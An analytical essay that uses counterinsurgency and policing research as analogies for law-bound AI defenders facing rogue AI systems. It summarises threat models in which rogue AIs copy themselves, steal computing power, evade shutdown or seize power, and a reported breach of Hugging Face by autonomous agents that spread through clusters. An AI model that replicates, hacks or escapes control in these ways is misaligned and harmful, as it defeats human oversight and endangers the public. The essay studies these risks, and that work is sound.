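# Counterinsurgency and Law Enforcement as Analogies for AI Defenders Bound by Rules

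## Why compare AI defenders with armies and police?

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on defender AIs, which are systems that people use lawfully, under human authority, to detect or stop hostile AI systems or hostile people. A rogue AI acts outside the control of any person or organisation, and the law does not restrain it, so it can steal money, break into computers and deceive people whenever that helps it. A defender AI has fewer options, because the people who run it answer to courts, regulators and customers and must keep it within the law.

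Armies and police forces have faced a version of this problem when fighting guerrillas, terrorists, mafias and, more recently, ransomware gangs. They kept, at least on paper, to rules that their opponents ignored. A rule-bound defender is any actor that must keep to law, procedure and territorial limits while protecting others. Most of these struggles were asymmetric conflicts, in which one side had far greater material power than the other, and the stronger side did not always win. Historians, political scientists and criminologists have studied them closely, and their work provides evidence on when legal restraint hurts the stronger side and when it helps. It is less clear how much of that evidence applies to software.

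A small example of the imbalance came in July 2026, when a system of autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. When they submitted real attack commands to commercial models, the providers' safety filters, which cannot tell an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, on their own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. A few days after the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that attackers' agents "obviously don't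 respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that OpenAI had traced the attack to a combination of its own models.

The rules that hindered the defenders here were companies' usage policies, not laws, and the defenders found a lawful way around them. Laws may be harder to get around. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and advised other companies to have a model of their own tested and ready before an attack. The policies delayed the defenders, but preparation could have prevented most of the delay.

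### The argument that the law holds defenders back

In the forum post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue that the law constrains defending AI systems but not attacking ones. They consider systems powerful enough to take control from humanity if they tried. A defending AI does what its controllers intend, and those people or companies must obey the law and are liable if they do not, so the AI effectively cannot act outside the law either. An attacking AI can spread to every server it manages to hack, manipulate people, and hire helpers with money from hacked accounts. Otto and SammyDMartin add that theft is profitable and that law-abiding AI systems cannot engage in it.

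Otto and SammyDMartin doubt that changing the law would solve the problem. Society would turn against a defender AI that broke the rules, and the more powerful the AI, the stronger the reaction. In the extreme case they imagine, the AI would have to take over the world before it could step even slightly outside the law. Legislators could instead write looser rules for defenders, but these might themselves endanger citizens or make their lives worse, and would be hard to pass while the public does not understand the danger.

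The argument about backlash looks overstated, because legislatures have loosened the rules for defenders quickly after a shock. President Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened American surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001. This example does less to weaken the worry about timing, because a fast-moving rogue AI might not leave legislatures seven weeks to act.

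Otto and SammyDMartin also acknowledge that the defender has some advantages that a lawless attacker lacks. Depending on who runs it, the defender may have lawful access to money, staff, channels of communication, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. They give these assets one sentence and do not weigh them against the attacker's freedom. Much of the research on insurgency and policing is about such assets and how defenders lose them.

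What a defender AI may do depends on its legal status. The post proposes five legal forms, each modelled on an existing human institution.

| Legal form | What it could do | Where its powers stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend clients' systems against clear attackers | Few legal options outside the clients' own servers |
| Police | Use wider public powers against lawbreakers | Can act only once an AI breaks the law, and only on its own state's territory |
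| Army | Act abroad without regard to an enemy state's domestic law | The law of war; usually no action against its own citizens; risk of starting a war |
| Security service | Run secret operations at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Exposure can lead to escalation |
| Sovereign (an AI that performs the functions of a state, or closely advises its leader) | Take any action that the constitution allows | The constitution; it may need a democratic mandate of its own |

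The police form has two gaps. A rogue AI might gain power without committing any crime, for instance by persuasion, which would leave the police no grounds to act. It might also stay outside their jurisdiction. If the owner of a dangerous AI wants it stopped, a defender can act with permission. But some owners will refuse, because they don't believe their AI is dangerous or because they want it to take over. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest that perhaps only an official police AI could act against these owners' wishes, and only after a breach of the law.

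All this is reasoning from definitions and imagined cases. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* says that current ideas about AI takeover rest on extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments, and it leaves open which side would win. One author, replying to a reader on the forum LessWrong, concluded that there was no consensus and that people should take both outcomes into account. The five institutions in the table have long track records, but the post makes little use of them.

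### Insurgents, terrorists and criminals

Those records come from several kinds of conflict. An insurgency is an organised armed campaign by a non-state group to overthrow, expel or break away from a government. Counterinsurgency is the government's military, police and political response, which can include land reform and amnesties as well as patrols. Counterterrorism is usually narrower. It aims to prevent attacks meant to frighten a population and to break up the groups that plan them, some of which have only a few dozen members and no prospect of governing. Law enforcement agencies detect, investigate and prosecute crimes under the supervision of courts, and most of the people they deal with do not want to replace the government.

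A state can treat the same group as both an insurgency and a criminal organization. In Northern Ireland, British soldiers patrolled against the Provisional IRA while prosecutors charged its members with murder and possession of explosives. The choice of label matters because it determines which powers the state may use.

An exercise at RAND, an American research institute, suggests that the same difficulty would arise with AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread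 through so many systems. The exercise records only the participants' judgement and cannot show how a real response would go, but it does indicate that a government would have to identify the attacker before it could sensibly choose between police and army.

In the online *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wrote that defensive AI systems "are not akin to the military, they are akin to the police". He said they would have jurisdiction only over AI systems, not over humans. That boundary would be hard to keep, because a defender AI that pursued a rogue AI would soon affect people who have rights. The rogue AI runs on computers that belong to somebody, and it may have human employees who do not know whom they work for.

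### Restraints on means, procedure and territory

People who complain that the law ties defenders' hands may have any of three kinds of restraint in mind, and the costs differ.

Restraints on means forbid certain acts outright. Police officers may not torture a suspect, and soldiers may not burn down a village because a guerrilla slept there. Under such a rule, a defender AI could not knock a hospital's network offline to reach an intruder inside it, no matter how strong the evidence that the intruder was there.

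Restraints on procedure permit an act only under certain conditions, such as a warrant, a standard of proof, or a senior official's approval. Their main drawback is delay, which matters more against software than against a burglar, since the agents at Hugging Face needed only a weekend to move through several clusters. But a government can shorten the delay without permitting anything new, for example by keeping judges on call at night or letting them approve certain emergency measures in advance.

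Territorial restraints limit where a defender may act. A French detective cannot make an arrest in Minsk, and a French court cannot order a Belarusian company to hand over a server. How much this hinders a defender depends almost entirely on the authorities across the border, who may help within the hour or not at all.

The five legal forms differ mainly in which of these restraints limits them most. A security company is limited most by territory, because its authority ends at its clients' servers. Police face all three restraints, and procedure governs most of their daily work. An army at war needs no warrant to attack an enemy position, but the law of war still forbids some weapons and some targets. Evidence about one kind of restraint is therefore of little use in judging the others. Even if a defender would gain nothing from torture, for example, having to obtain warrants could still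 hinder its work.

### The same history, used by both sides

Optimists about AI can point out that every country has crime, but states usually contain their criminals, and very few criminals come close to running a country. In an interview with Gizmodo, LeCun said that society has many checks and balances "to prevent evil from having infinite power", as well as rules and laws that keep the economy in order. He said the same would be true for AI.

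Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, was far more pessimistic about AI systems that can copy themselves between computers, earn enough to cover their running costs, and change to avoid detection. He argued that once such a system was loose, restarting every large cloud provider would not get rid of it. People could download it again, or copies could lie dormant on private machines, and one surviving copy would be enough for it to spread again.

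The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied under the post that he thought this threat was overrated for any system short of superintelligence. He argued that rogue AIs would live on the fringes of society and fight off constant efforts to find them, while trying to keep up with leading laboratories that had far more computing power. Growth would make them easier to detect. Ngo accepted that their crimes might be hard to stop, but expected it to be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing power. Another commenter objected that rogue AIs might end up with more computing power than the laboratories, since they could steal it and the laboratories had to obey the law.

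Hjalmar Wijk, another researcher in the exchange, then compared rogue AIs to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which "seem to be very difficult to fully eliminate" even when their opponents spend heavily on the effort. The chips that run AI models were on sale or for rent around the world with few identity checks. A rogue AI could pay people to buy them in shops, set up sham start-ups to order more, and work as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security.

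In the same comment, Wijk conceded that the world could probably shut rogue AIs out of most of the chip supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen over time as producers handled newer chips with more care. Wijk claimed only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability, in a world much like that of 2024, might be hard to shut down completely. Wijk did not claim that they would get hold of even 5 per cent of the world's AI chips, or that the ability to survive would be enough for a takeover.

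So LeCun and Wijk could both be right. Suppression keeps a threat small enough to live with, and elimination removes it entirely. A baker in an old building can keep the number of mice low with traps, clean floors and sealed flour bins. Most bakers settle for that, because getting rid of every mouse would mean opening up the walls, probably the neighbours' too, and one surviving pair could start the infestation again.

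They can settle for traps because a few mice do little damage. Otto and SammyDMartin give a reason to think a few rogue AIs might be different. Under what they call the "single domain theorem", a defender that succeeds everywhere else still loses if the attacker can win in one domain where victory is enough for a takeover. This is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether such a domain exists and how much an attacker would need to win there. Their plausible candidate is the ability to make an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon. If a handful of surviving copies could do that, suppression would not be enough, though societies could probably live with survivors that could only steal and defraud, as they live with burglars.

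Ryan Greenblatt, who argued with Ngo in the same exchange, saw another problem with letting some rogue AIs survive. If governments agreed to slow AI development, rogue AIs might continue it anyway, and Greenblatt guessed that this could make a serious slowdown about 20 per cent less likely to work. Greenblatt also suspected that complete defence might require "really crazy things that organizations are unwilling to do", such as releasing AI agents, still under human control, that might commit crimes to get free energy. If so, limits on what defenders may do would obstruct elimination much sooner than suppression.

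### When a historical finding carries over

Both sides can find examples in history, so choosing the more striking one proves little. A finding about human conflicts applies to AI only if the chain of causes behind it is also present in the AI case.

Imprisonment reduces crime partly because a burglar in a cell cannot also be out breaking into houses. This finding does not transfer to a rogue AI with copies running on several servers, because police who seize one server do not stop the other copies. Findings about tracing money may transfer better. Detectives can sometimes find a gang through its payments, because the gang has to buy things from outsiders who keep records. A rogue AI that rents computing power has to do the same, so the method may work against it as long as it pays for computing power instead of stealing it.

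The test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what caused the original result, and scholars often disagree about that. It applies to both pessimists and optimists. Some insurgents outlasted armies because villagers fed them and neighbouring states sheltered them, so Wijk's comparison holds only if a rogue AI has similar support, such as chip sellers who don't check who their buyers are. LeCun's comparison relies on policing, which depends on victims reporting crimes and offenders fearing prison, and a rogue AI may have no comparable fear.

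## Why do strong states sometimes lose small wars?

Strong states usually beat much weaker opponents, but their success rate fell over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's article *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) lists 197 asymmetric wars fought between 1800 and 1998, of which the weaker side won nearly 30 per cent. His 2005 book of the same title gives the figures by half-century. The stronger side won 88 per cent of these wars in 1800–49, 80 per cent in 1850–99, 65 per cent in 1900–49 and 49 per cent in 1950–99.

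The list includes only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average. It leaves out revolts that the police broke up in the first month and grievances that never became revolts because revolt looked hopeless, so the odds for a random group of rebels are probably much worse than three in ten. Strong states can also decline to fight wars they expect to lose, which skews the sample in the other direction.

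### How strong is strong?

Arreguín-Toft measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's total, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and calls a war asymmetric if the result is still at least five times the weaker side's total. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the sum is:

(194 million people × 2.5 million troops ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million people × 0.256 million troops) ≈ 50

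His own figures are 49 to 1 for the two countries alone and 53 to 1 with their allies.

Multiplying population by troops makes the gap look larger than most people would expect. The United States had about ten times as many people as North Vietnam and ten times as many troops, which gives a ratio of 100, or 50 after halving. A state with a little over three times its enemy's population and troops would qualify as the strong side. The measure also ignores wealth and weapons, and it counts what a state could send to a war rather than what it does send. At the peak of the fighting in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population.

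### Mack's argument from unequal stakes

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), Andrew Mack tried to explain why strong states commit so little of their strength and then give up. The Algerian and Vietnamese rebels could not invade France or the United States, while French and American soldiers were occupying their countries. Mack argued that the rebels were therefore fighting for survival, while for the outside power the war was one policy among many, competing with schools, pensions and tax cuts for money and attention.

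The burdens of the war then build up. In a war for national survival, people accept casualties, conscription and higher taxes as necessary. When survival is not at stake, civilians and soldiers start to ask what the sacrifices are for. The quarrel over the war becomes another burden, because it takes over politics and leaves the government little time for anything else. Sending more troops to try to win makes the quarrel worse, while bringing troops home weakens the army in the field. Eventually, the politicians who want to leave outnumber those who want to stay.

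On this account, the rebels can win without defeating the enemy's army if they avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's remark that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose".

France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 men there, and losing the battle of Dien Bien Phu, which involved 3 per cent of them, was enough to destroy the government's ability to continue the war. In Algeria, France eventually deployed 400,000 men and wiped out the rebels' network in Algiers, but it abandoned the war within four years of that victory.

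Mack explains moral objections to a war in the same way. The deliberate bombing of civilians in Dresden caused no moral outrage in Britain during the Second World War, but the bombing and napalm in Vietnam set off widespread protest in America. Mack attributes the difference to the British belief that their country's survival was at stake, not to greater callousness. In his view, people who believe this ask fewer questions about methods. If he is right, the limits a public puts on its defenders depend partly on how much danger it thinks it is in. Otto and SammyDMartin's prediction that society would turn against a rule-breaking defender AI might fail if people were frightened enough.

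Mack ended by applying the argument to two wars still going on in 1974. He thought Portugal would have to leave its African colonies, and it had done so by the end of 1975. He wrote that for Britain in Northern Ireland the question was "no longer whether to withdraw but rather when and how". But the British army's operation there lasted until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

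### Arreguín-Toft's argument from strategy

One of Arreguín-Toft's three objections to Mack is that a state's power does not determine how much it cares about winning a war. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders had persuaded themselves that they had to defeat two tiny Boer republics because the empire depended on India and India depended on the sea route round the Cape. American leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of their credibility everywhere.

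Arreguín-Toft also objected that discontent takes time to grow, and that Mack does not explain why some wars last long enough for it to grow while others end quickly. Mack had pointed to guerrilla warfare, but Arreguín-Toft replied that weak sides do not always use it and that some guerrillas lose quickly anyway.

Arreguín-Toft's remaining objection is that if unequal power explained defeat, the strong side's success rate should not have fallen across two centuries of wars with similarly large gaps in power. Mack has a partial answer. He thought nineteenth-century colonial armies won so easily because their opponents met them in open battle, and that later opponents learned not to. But this makes strategy the cause of the change, which is close to Arreguín-Toft's own theory.

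That theory divides strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight by attacking its armed forces, and indirect ones, which target its will to fight. The weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, chiefly through violence against civilians. The theory predicts the winner from the combination of the two sides' strategies.

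| Strong side's strategy | Against an open defence | Against guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attack on the enemy's forces | Strong side wins quickly | Weak side wins a long war |
| Barbarism, including the bombing of civilians | Weak side wins | Strong side wins |

The strong side has its full advantage when both sides use the same approach, but if their approaches differ, the weak side can avoid or absorb attacks and the war drags on. The leaders of a far stronger state have usually promised a quick victory, so delay makes them look incompetent and causes the discontent that Mack described. Arreguín-Toft thus keeps Mack's mechanism but limits it to wars that last longer than the strong side expected.

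The results fit the theory fairly well. Strong sides won 76 per cent of same-approach wars, and weak sides won 63 per cent of opposite-approach wars. Same-approach wars lasted 2.69 years on average and opposite-approach wars 4.86 years. Opposite-approach wars also became more common, rising from 6 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22 per cent in 1950–98. Arreguín-Toft attributes this rise to rebels copying Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China while the American and Soviet armies were preparing for a tank war in Europe.

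The prediction that barbarism defeats guerrillas is a problem for the view that law-abiding defenders will win. Guerrillas leave their farms and families within the enemy's reach, so they depend on the enemy's restraint. In 1900 the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender, and faith in British civility was the deciding reason to fight on as guerrillas. The British then put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and Britain won the war.

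Arreguín-Toft did not recommend barbarism. He thought it could win a war but always backfired when the aim was to govern the population afterwards, and gave French torture in Algeria as his example. His category is also very broad. It includes the Phoenix programme in Vietnam, which used intelligence to find and kill Viet Cong leaders, and which he placed at the mildest end. Whatever its legality, targeting particular people for their role in the insurgency is very different from burning villages or bombing cities, so a success for Phoenix would be little evidence of whether those methods work.

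Arreguín-Toft also described a lawful method that worked. In the north of South Vietnam, American marines lived and patrolled with village militias, secured one hamlet at a time, and expanded the area they held until it met the next platoon's. He took this as proof that an army could fight guerrillas within the laws of war. In his account, the main drawback of obeying the law is that fighting takes longer, and he advised governments to prepare their voters for a long war before starting one.

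### Local knowledge, war aims and public opinion

In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson attribute the same decline to how armies supply themselves. They studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Great powers defeated 81 per cent of the insurgencies they fought before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards, while other states went from 80 to 33 per cent.

Until the First World War, armies took most of their food, water and fodder from the people around them, often by force. This was hard on the population, but soldiers learned the local languages and feuds and found out who held power in each place. A modern army runs on fuel and spare parts that villages cannot provide, so it ships in supplies. It also keeps its soldiers on large bases and needs many of them to maintain vehicles. As a result, they learn less about the population, a problem Lyall and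 Wilson call "information starvation". Soldiers who cannot tell insurgents from bystanders punish both, and bystanders who expect punishment either way may find it safer to join the insurgents. In Vietnam, hamlets protected by lightly equipped marines were rated more politically reliable than similar hamlets under the army's mechanised units.

The long decline alone is weak evidence for this, because nationalism, mass literacy and much else changed over the same period. Lyall and Wilson provide better evidence by comparing armies within the period after 1917. The estimated probability of victory was 50 per cent lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised quarter. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 7 to 89 per cent.

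Mehrl's later study, *Rage and the Machines* (2023), found no relationship between mechanisation and civilian deaths in data for 1989–2016, although an army that cannot identify its enemies would be expected to kill more civilians by mistake. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* draws on American and British units in Iraq to argue that how commanders use their vehicles matters as well as how many they have.

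Patricia Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, looked at what the strong state wanted. An army can achieve some aims by force alone, such as driving another army out of Kuwait. Other aims require the enemy to change its behaviour, and force can only make refusal more painful. The lives and money such a war takes depend on how much pain the enemy will bear, which the strong state cannot know in advance and tends to underestimate. In Sullivan's later figures for major powers, summarised on the Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan* page, interventions with aims that force alone could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75 per cent succeeded. Those that needed the target's compliance lasted 36 months on average, and fewer than half achieved their main aim.

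Sullivan also built a statistical model of 122 wars and interventions since 1945. The model gave the right result in 80 per cent of them, according to *power play*, a University of Georgia news item about her research. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 per cent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 per cent chance in the Gulf War of 1991. Both wars were long over, so these estimates are less impressive than real forecasts.

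A defender AI would face the same division between aims. It would not need anyone's consent to shut down a rogue AI on a server it could lawfully reach, but it would need a foreign owner's consent to get that owner to shut one down.

Gil Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) comes closest to the complaint that rules restrict defenders too much. Lyall and Wilson summarise its argument as being that educated voters will not accept the casualties or moral compromises needed to defeat insurgents. Merom wrote that democracies find it "extremely difficult to escalate the level of violence and brutality" far enough to win. Adam Cianciara, in *How the Strong Lose Wars* (2012), objects that the United States inflicted enormous casualties in Vietnam and still lost, and that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, failed in Afghanistan.

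Merom is the only one of these writers who makes restraint the main cause of defeat. An army with no legal limits could still lose because it did not know whom to look for, or because it wanted something that only its enemy could give.

### Problems with the evidence

Arreguín-Toft coded stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side, so the Korean War, which ended in an armistice close to where it began, counts as a loss. Lyall and Wilson do the same in their graph of the long decline, though their statistical models treat draws as a separate outcome. This coding makes sense if the strong side set out to conquer something. But a government that only wanted to stay in office may find a stalemate acceptable, much as a police force may accept suppressing crime without eliminating it.

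The list also mixes very different kinds of war. Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 counts as a victory for the weak side, although Japan fought with a modern army and navy. Lyall and Wilson criticise Arreguín-Toft for combining conventional wars with guerrilla wars and urban revolts, and for using simple cross-tabulations that cannot separate the effect of strategy from other causes such as terrain or type of government.

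Strategies are harder to code than populations. Arreguín-Toft coded them from the history of each war, already knowing the result. When strategies changed during a war, he used the final combination, so the South African War, which ended with barbarism against guerrillas, counts as a same-approach victory. He argued that merging phases makes the test harder for his theory. But under this rule, a state that changes strategy until one works will always appear to have chosen well.

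The most famous guerrilla victories are a particular problem for Arreguín-Toft's theory, which is difficult to refute if they can be coded either way. He writes in a footnote that he coded the American war in Vietnam as opposite-approach, but his appendix lists it as same-approach. The appendix also lists the French defeats in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan as same-approach. If these codes are right, the theory wrongly predicts that the strong side would win all four wars. If they are mistakes, correcting them would help the theory, because the weak side's record in opposite-approach wars would improve from 14 wins out of 22 to 18 out of 26.

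Even if we accept the way the wars were coded, strategy cannot be the main reason strong states lose. The strong side had more than twice as many failures in same-approach wars as in opposite-approach wars, because same-approach wars were much more common.

The theory also assumes that the strong side attacked first. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that the weak side began eleven of the wars on his list. The assumption fits rebellions even less well. Cianciara counted 15 civil wars between 1990 and 2008 that were asymmetric or probably so, and the stronger side started only six.

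### When the strong side is fighting for survival

Mack made an exception to his argument about unequal wars for white settlers in places such as Rhodesia, who could not go home if they lost. He expected settlers who broke with the mother country to be a more formidable enemy than that much stronger state, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. He regarded these conflicts as symmetric, since both sides were fighting for survival. Rhodesia's settlers held out for years, but the country came under majority rule in 1980.

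Cianciara's civil wars provide a broader test, because the government's own territory was usually at stake. Of the 15 wars, the stronger side won four, the weaker side won three, seven ended in stalemate, and outside intervention settled one. The sample is small, and losing territory is not the same as ceasing to exist, but the pattern suggests that high stakes make a government less likely to give up but not much more likely to win. Russia left Chechnya in 1996 after losing a war there, but the problem remained on its own territory, and Russia went back three years later.

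Lyall and Wilson's results partly support Mack's argument. After 1918, foreign occupiers were 59 per cent less likely to win than governments fighting on their own soil, other things being equal, as one would expect if outsiders care less. External support for the insurgents also greatly reduced the government's chances. But low stakes cannot explain why success rates fell at least as steeply for states that were not great powers, many of which were fighting rebels at home, as for the great powers.

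So a defender with nowhere to retreat to would avoid the loss of political will that drove France from Algeria, but it would still have to find its enemy. People defending themselves against an AI that was trying to take over the world would be in that position, provided they knew what the AI was trying to do. Mack insisted that what ultimately matters is what the opponents of a war "believe to be at stake", whether or not they are right. A rogue AI that seemed only to steal money and computing power would look like a limited problem, and voters might soon tire of paying to hunt it down.

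## Do democracies fight insurgents worse than autocracies?

Many writers on small wars expect democracies to lose them because voters tire of casualties. An elected government has to admit its losses and face an election, while a dictator can hide the dead and need fear only a coup or a revolution. In a democracy, reporters can also film the fighting, and protesters can organise openly against it. Mack and Merom both thought that opposition at home could end a war the army was not losing.

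Others think democracies are too gentle to fight insurgents well. *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency* (Engelhardt, 1992) quotes Richard Gabriel, who concluded from Israel's war in Lebanon that fighting guerrillas takes "ruthless interrogations and even executions". Gabriel thought a democratic army that used such methods would lose support at home.

The opposite view is that democracy prevents revolts and helps to end them. A dictator can stay in power by enriching a few generals, but a leader who needs millions of votes does better to spend on things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. People who have these things and can vote the government out have less reason to take up arms. If some rebel anyway, the government can move troops on those roads, and the population is more willing to help it. Robert Thompson, a British specialist in guerrilla warfare, argued that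 a government that breaks the law in such a war "forfeits the right to be called a government" and cannot expect its people to obey the law either.

### Counting wins and losses

Engelhardt compared the ten countries that had fought the most and largest counterinsurgencies since 1945. Five were democracies (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) and five were not (the Soviet Union, China, Cuba, South Africa, and Portugal before 1974). He read the histories of their 25 wars and judged whether each government had achieved its original aims. The democracies succeeded in 6 of 16 wars (37.5 per cent) and the others in 3 of 9 (33 per cent).

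Britain had four of the democracies' six victories. The other four democracies won only two of their nine wars. One of those wins was the French campaign in Madagascar in 1947–48, the only case in which Engelhardt thought a democracy had used methods like those of the dictatorships. With so few wars, the near-tie between democracies and dictatorships could easily be luck.

Engelhardt did see a difference in how much the two kinds of government would endure. In his table, democracies had an average of about 550 soldiers killed in the wars they won or partly won, and about 12,700 in the wars they lost. (His text gives 639 and 14,508, apparently because he divided by one war too few each time.) But Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam account for almost all the deaths in the lost wars. The other five defeats with known casualties averaged fewer than 500 deaths, slightly below the average for the successes,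 so heavy losses cannot explain those defeats.

Dictatorships sometimes kept fighting despite much heavier losses. In proportion to population, Portugal's losses in its African wars were five times American losses in Vietnam, while Israel, with a third of Portugal's population, had mass protests after losing about 600 men in Lebanon. Portugal still won none of its three wars, and disillusioned veterans led the coup that overthrew the dictatorship in 1974. Engelhardt suggests that democracies may avoid this fate because their citizens can force them to give up sooner.

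Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, raised two objections to earlier research. The first is that most studies looked only at democracies, so they could not show whether autocracies would have done better. The second is that democracies usually choose to fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers, while most autocracies face rebels at home, so a simple count of victories compares governments fighting different kinds of war. Engelhardt looked at both democracies and autocracies, so only the second objection applies to his work.

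Zhukov (2010), in *Counterinsurgency in a Non-Democratic State*, gives raw success rates since the First World War of 42.8 per cent for autocracies and 29.7 per cent for democracies. But democracies were more often fighting as foreign occupiers, who are much less likely to win, as Lyall and Wilson had found. Zhukov calculated from their data that 53 per cent of democracies' campaigns were foreign occupations, against 31 per cent for other states.

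Lyall matched each democracy's war with an autocracy's war that was similar in other ways likely to affect the result. Across insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, he found no relationship between democracy and a war's outcome or length. The autocracies' better raw record therefore seems to come mainly from the kinds of war they fought.

### Revolts that never start

Matching cannot correct for the omission of wars that did not happen, so it misses any effect democracy has on preventing insurgencies. Getmansky (2013), in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, compares the usual method to testing vitamin C on patients already in hospital with flu. Even if the vitamin did not help those patients, it might have stopped other people from catching flu.

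This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by observing cases that are not a random sample. Suppose 100 groups in democracies and 100 in autocracies are considering revolt, and half of each hundred are weak and half are strong. The democracies win over all the weak groups with schools and elections, so only the 50 strong groups revolt there, while all 100 revolt in the autocracies. The numbers below are invented.

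| | Weak groups | Strong groups | Government's overall record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies | None revolt (the government would have won 90%) | 50 revolt; the government wins 25 (50%) | 25 wins in 50 wars (50%) |
| Autocracies | 50 revolt; the government wins 35 (70%) | 50 revolt; the government wins 15 (30%) | 50 wins in 100 wars (50%) |

The democracies are 20 percentage points better against both strong and weak groups, but their overall record is no better because they fight only the strong ones. Conversely, if democracies made concessions to strong groups and fought only weak ones, their record would make them look more capable than they are.

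To look for such an effect, Getmansky needed data on peaceful countries as well as those at war. She included all countries with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007 and counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths a year, far below the usual threshold of 1,000. She left out foreign interventions, such as the American one in Vietnam, because governments enter them for different reasons. In the insurgencies that remained, governments won outright in 40 per cent of cases and with minor concessions in another 19 per cent, while the rebels won 18 per cent.

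Getmansky also separated two features of democracy that might have opposite effects. The first is how many people's support a leader needs to stay in office, which she used as a proxy for how much the government provides for the public. The second is how much institutions such as courts and legislatures limit what the leader can decide alone.

Insurgencies were about half as likely to begin in a given year in countries whose leaders needed broad support as in otherwise similar countries (the 95 per cent confidence interval is 30 to 80 per cent of the other countries' risk). In Turkey, for example, the leader's base of support narrowed after a coup in 1980, and a Kurdish insurgency began in 1984. Once a war had started, whether leaders needed broad support made no detectable difference to who won.

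Limits on the leader, the closest these studies come to a measure of legal restraint, had no detectable effect on whether wars began or how they ended. Getmansky concludes that strong courts and legislatures do not make democracies worse at counterinsurgency.

That conclusion is a little too firm. She estimated that constrained leaders were slightly less likely to win, but the margin of error was much larger than the effect, so the data would fit either a moderate handicap or a moderate advantage. The lack of an effect on the start of wars is also hard to interpret. Rebels might be more willing to challenge a constrained government, while such a government might be more willing to make a deal with them, and these tendencies could cancel out.

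Her measure of public provision is also indirect, because it is based on how a country chooses its leaders rather than how many schools it builds. The lower risk of revolt might therefore come from the chance to vote a government out. Either way, this kind of prevention works on people who want something a government can give them, and a rogue AI might not want any such thing.

Brookings (2017) summarises research covering 1816–1992 which found that harsh autocracies, like democracies, have few civil wars, and that regimes in between have the most. This suggests that repression can also prevent revolts. Getmansky warns, however, that the high risk for in-between regimes is partly an illusion, because political violence itself affects some of the scores that place a country in that group.

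*Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency* (Asal, Deloughery and Sin, 2016), a later study, supports the pessimists. It distinguished between competition for office and political inclusion. Neither affected success by itself, but states that combined them lost much more often. Asal and colleagues attribute this to values, arguing that inclusive democracies are less willing to be as ruthless as victory requires.

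The invented table suggests another explanation. If inclusion satisfies most of the groups that might have rebelled, inclusive democracies will mainly fight the groups that nothing could satisfy, and they will lose more of their wars even if their soldiers are no gentler than anyone else's. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how governments behaved during the wars.

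### How autocracies fight

Autocracies defeat insurgents more often than the usual advice on counterinsurgency suggests. *Death Solves All Problems* (Byman 2016) cites a RAND study of insurgencies up to 2010, in which autocracies won 16 of 40 conflicts outright and lost 12. Most of the rest ended with gains for both sides. Byman calls this record almost as good as that of democracies.

In Byman's account, repression works for autocracies partly because of its scale. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union deported about a tenth of the Baltic population, which left the guerrillas there without food and supplies. Autocracies also already have informers and travel controls for watching their citizens, which they use against insurgents. In the 1990s, Algerian agents infiltrated rebel groups and pushed them towards more extreme behaviour. Censorship helps limit war-weariness. Independent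 television turned many Russians against the first Chechen war, while state control of the media kept discontent lower during the second.

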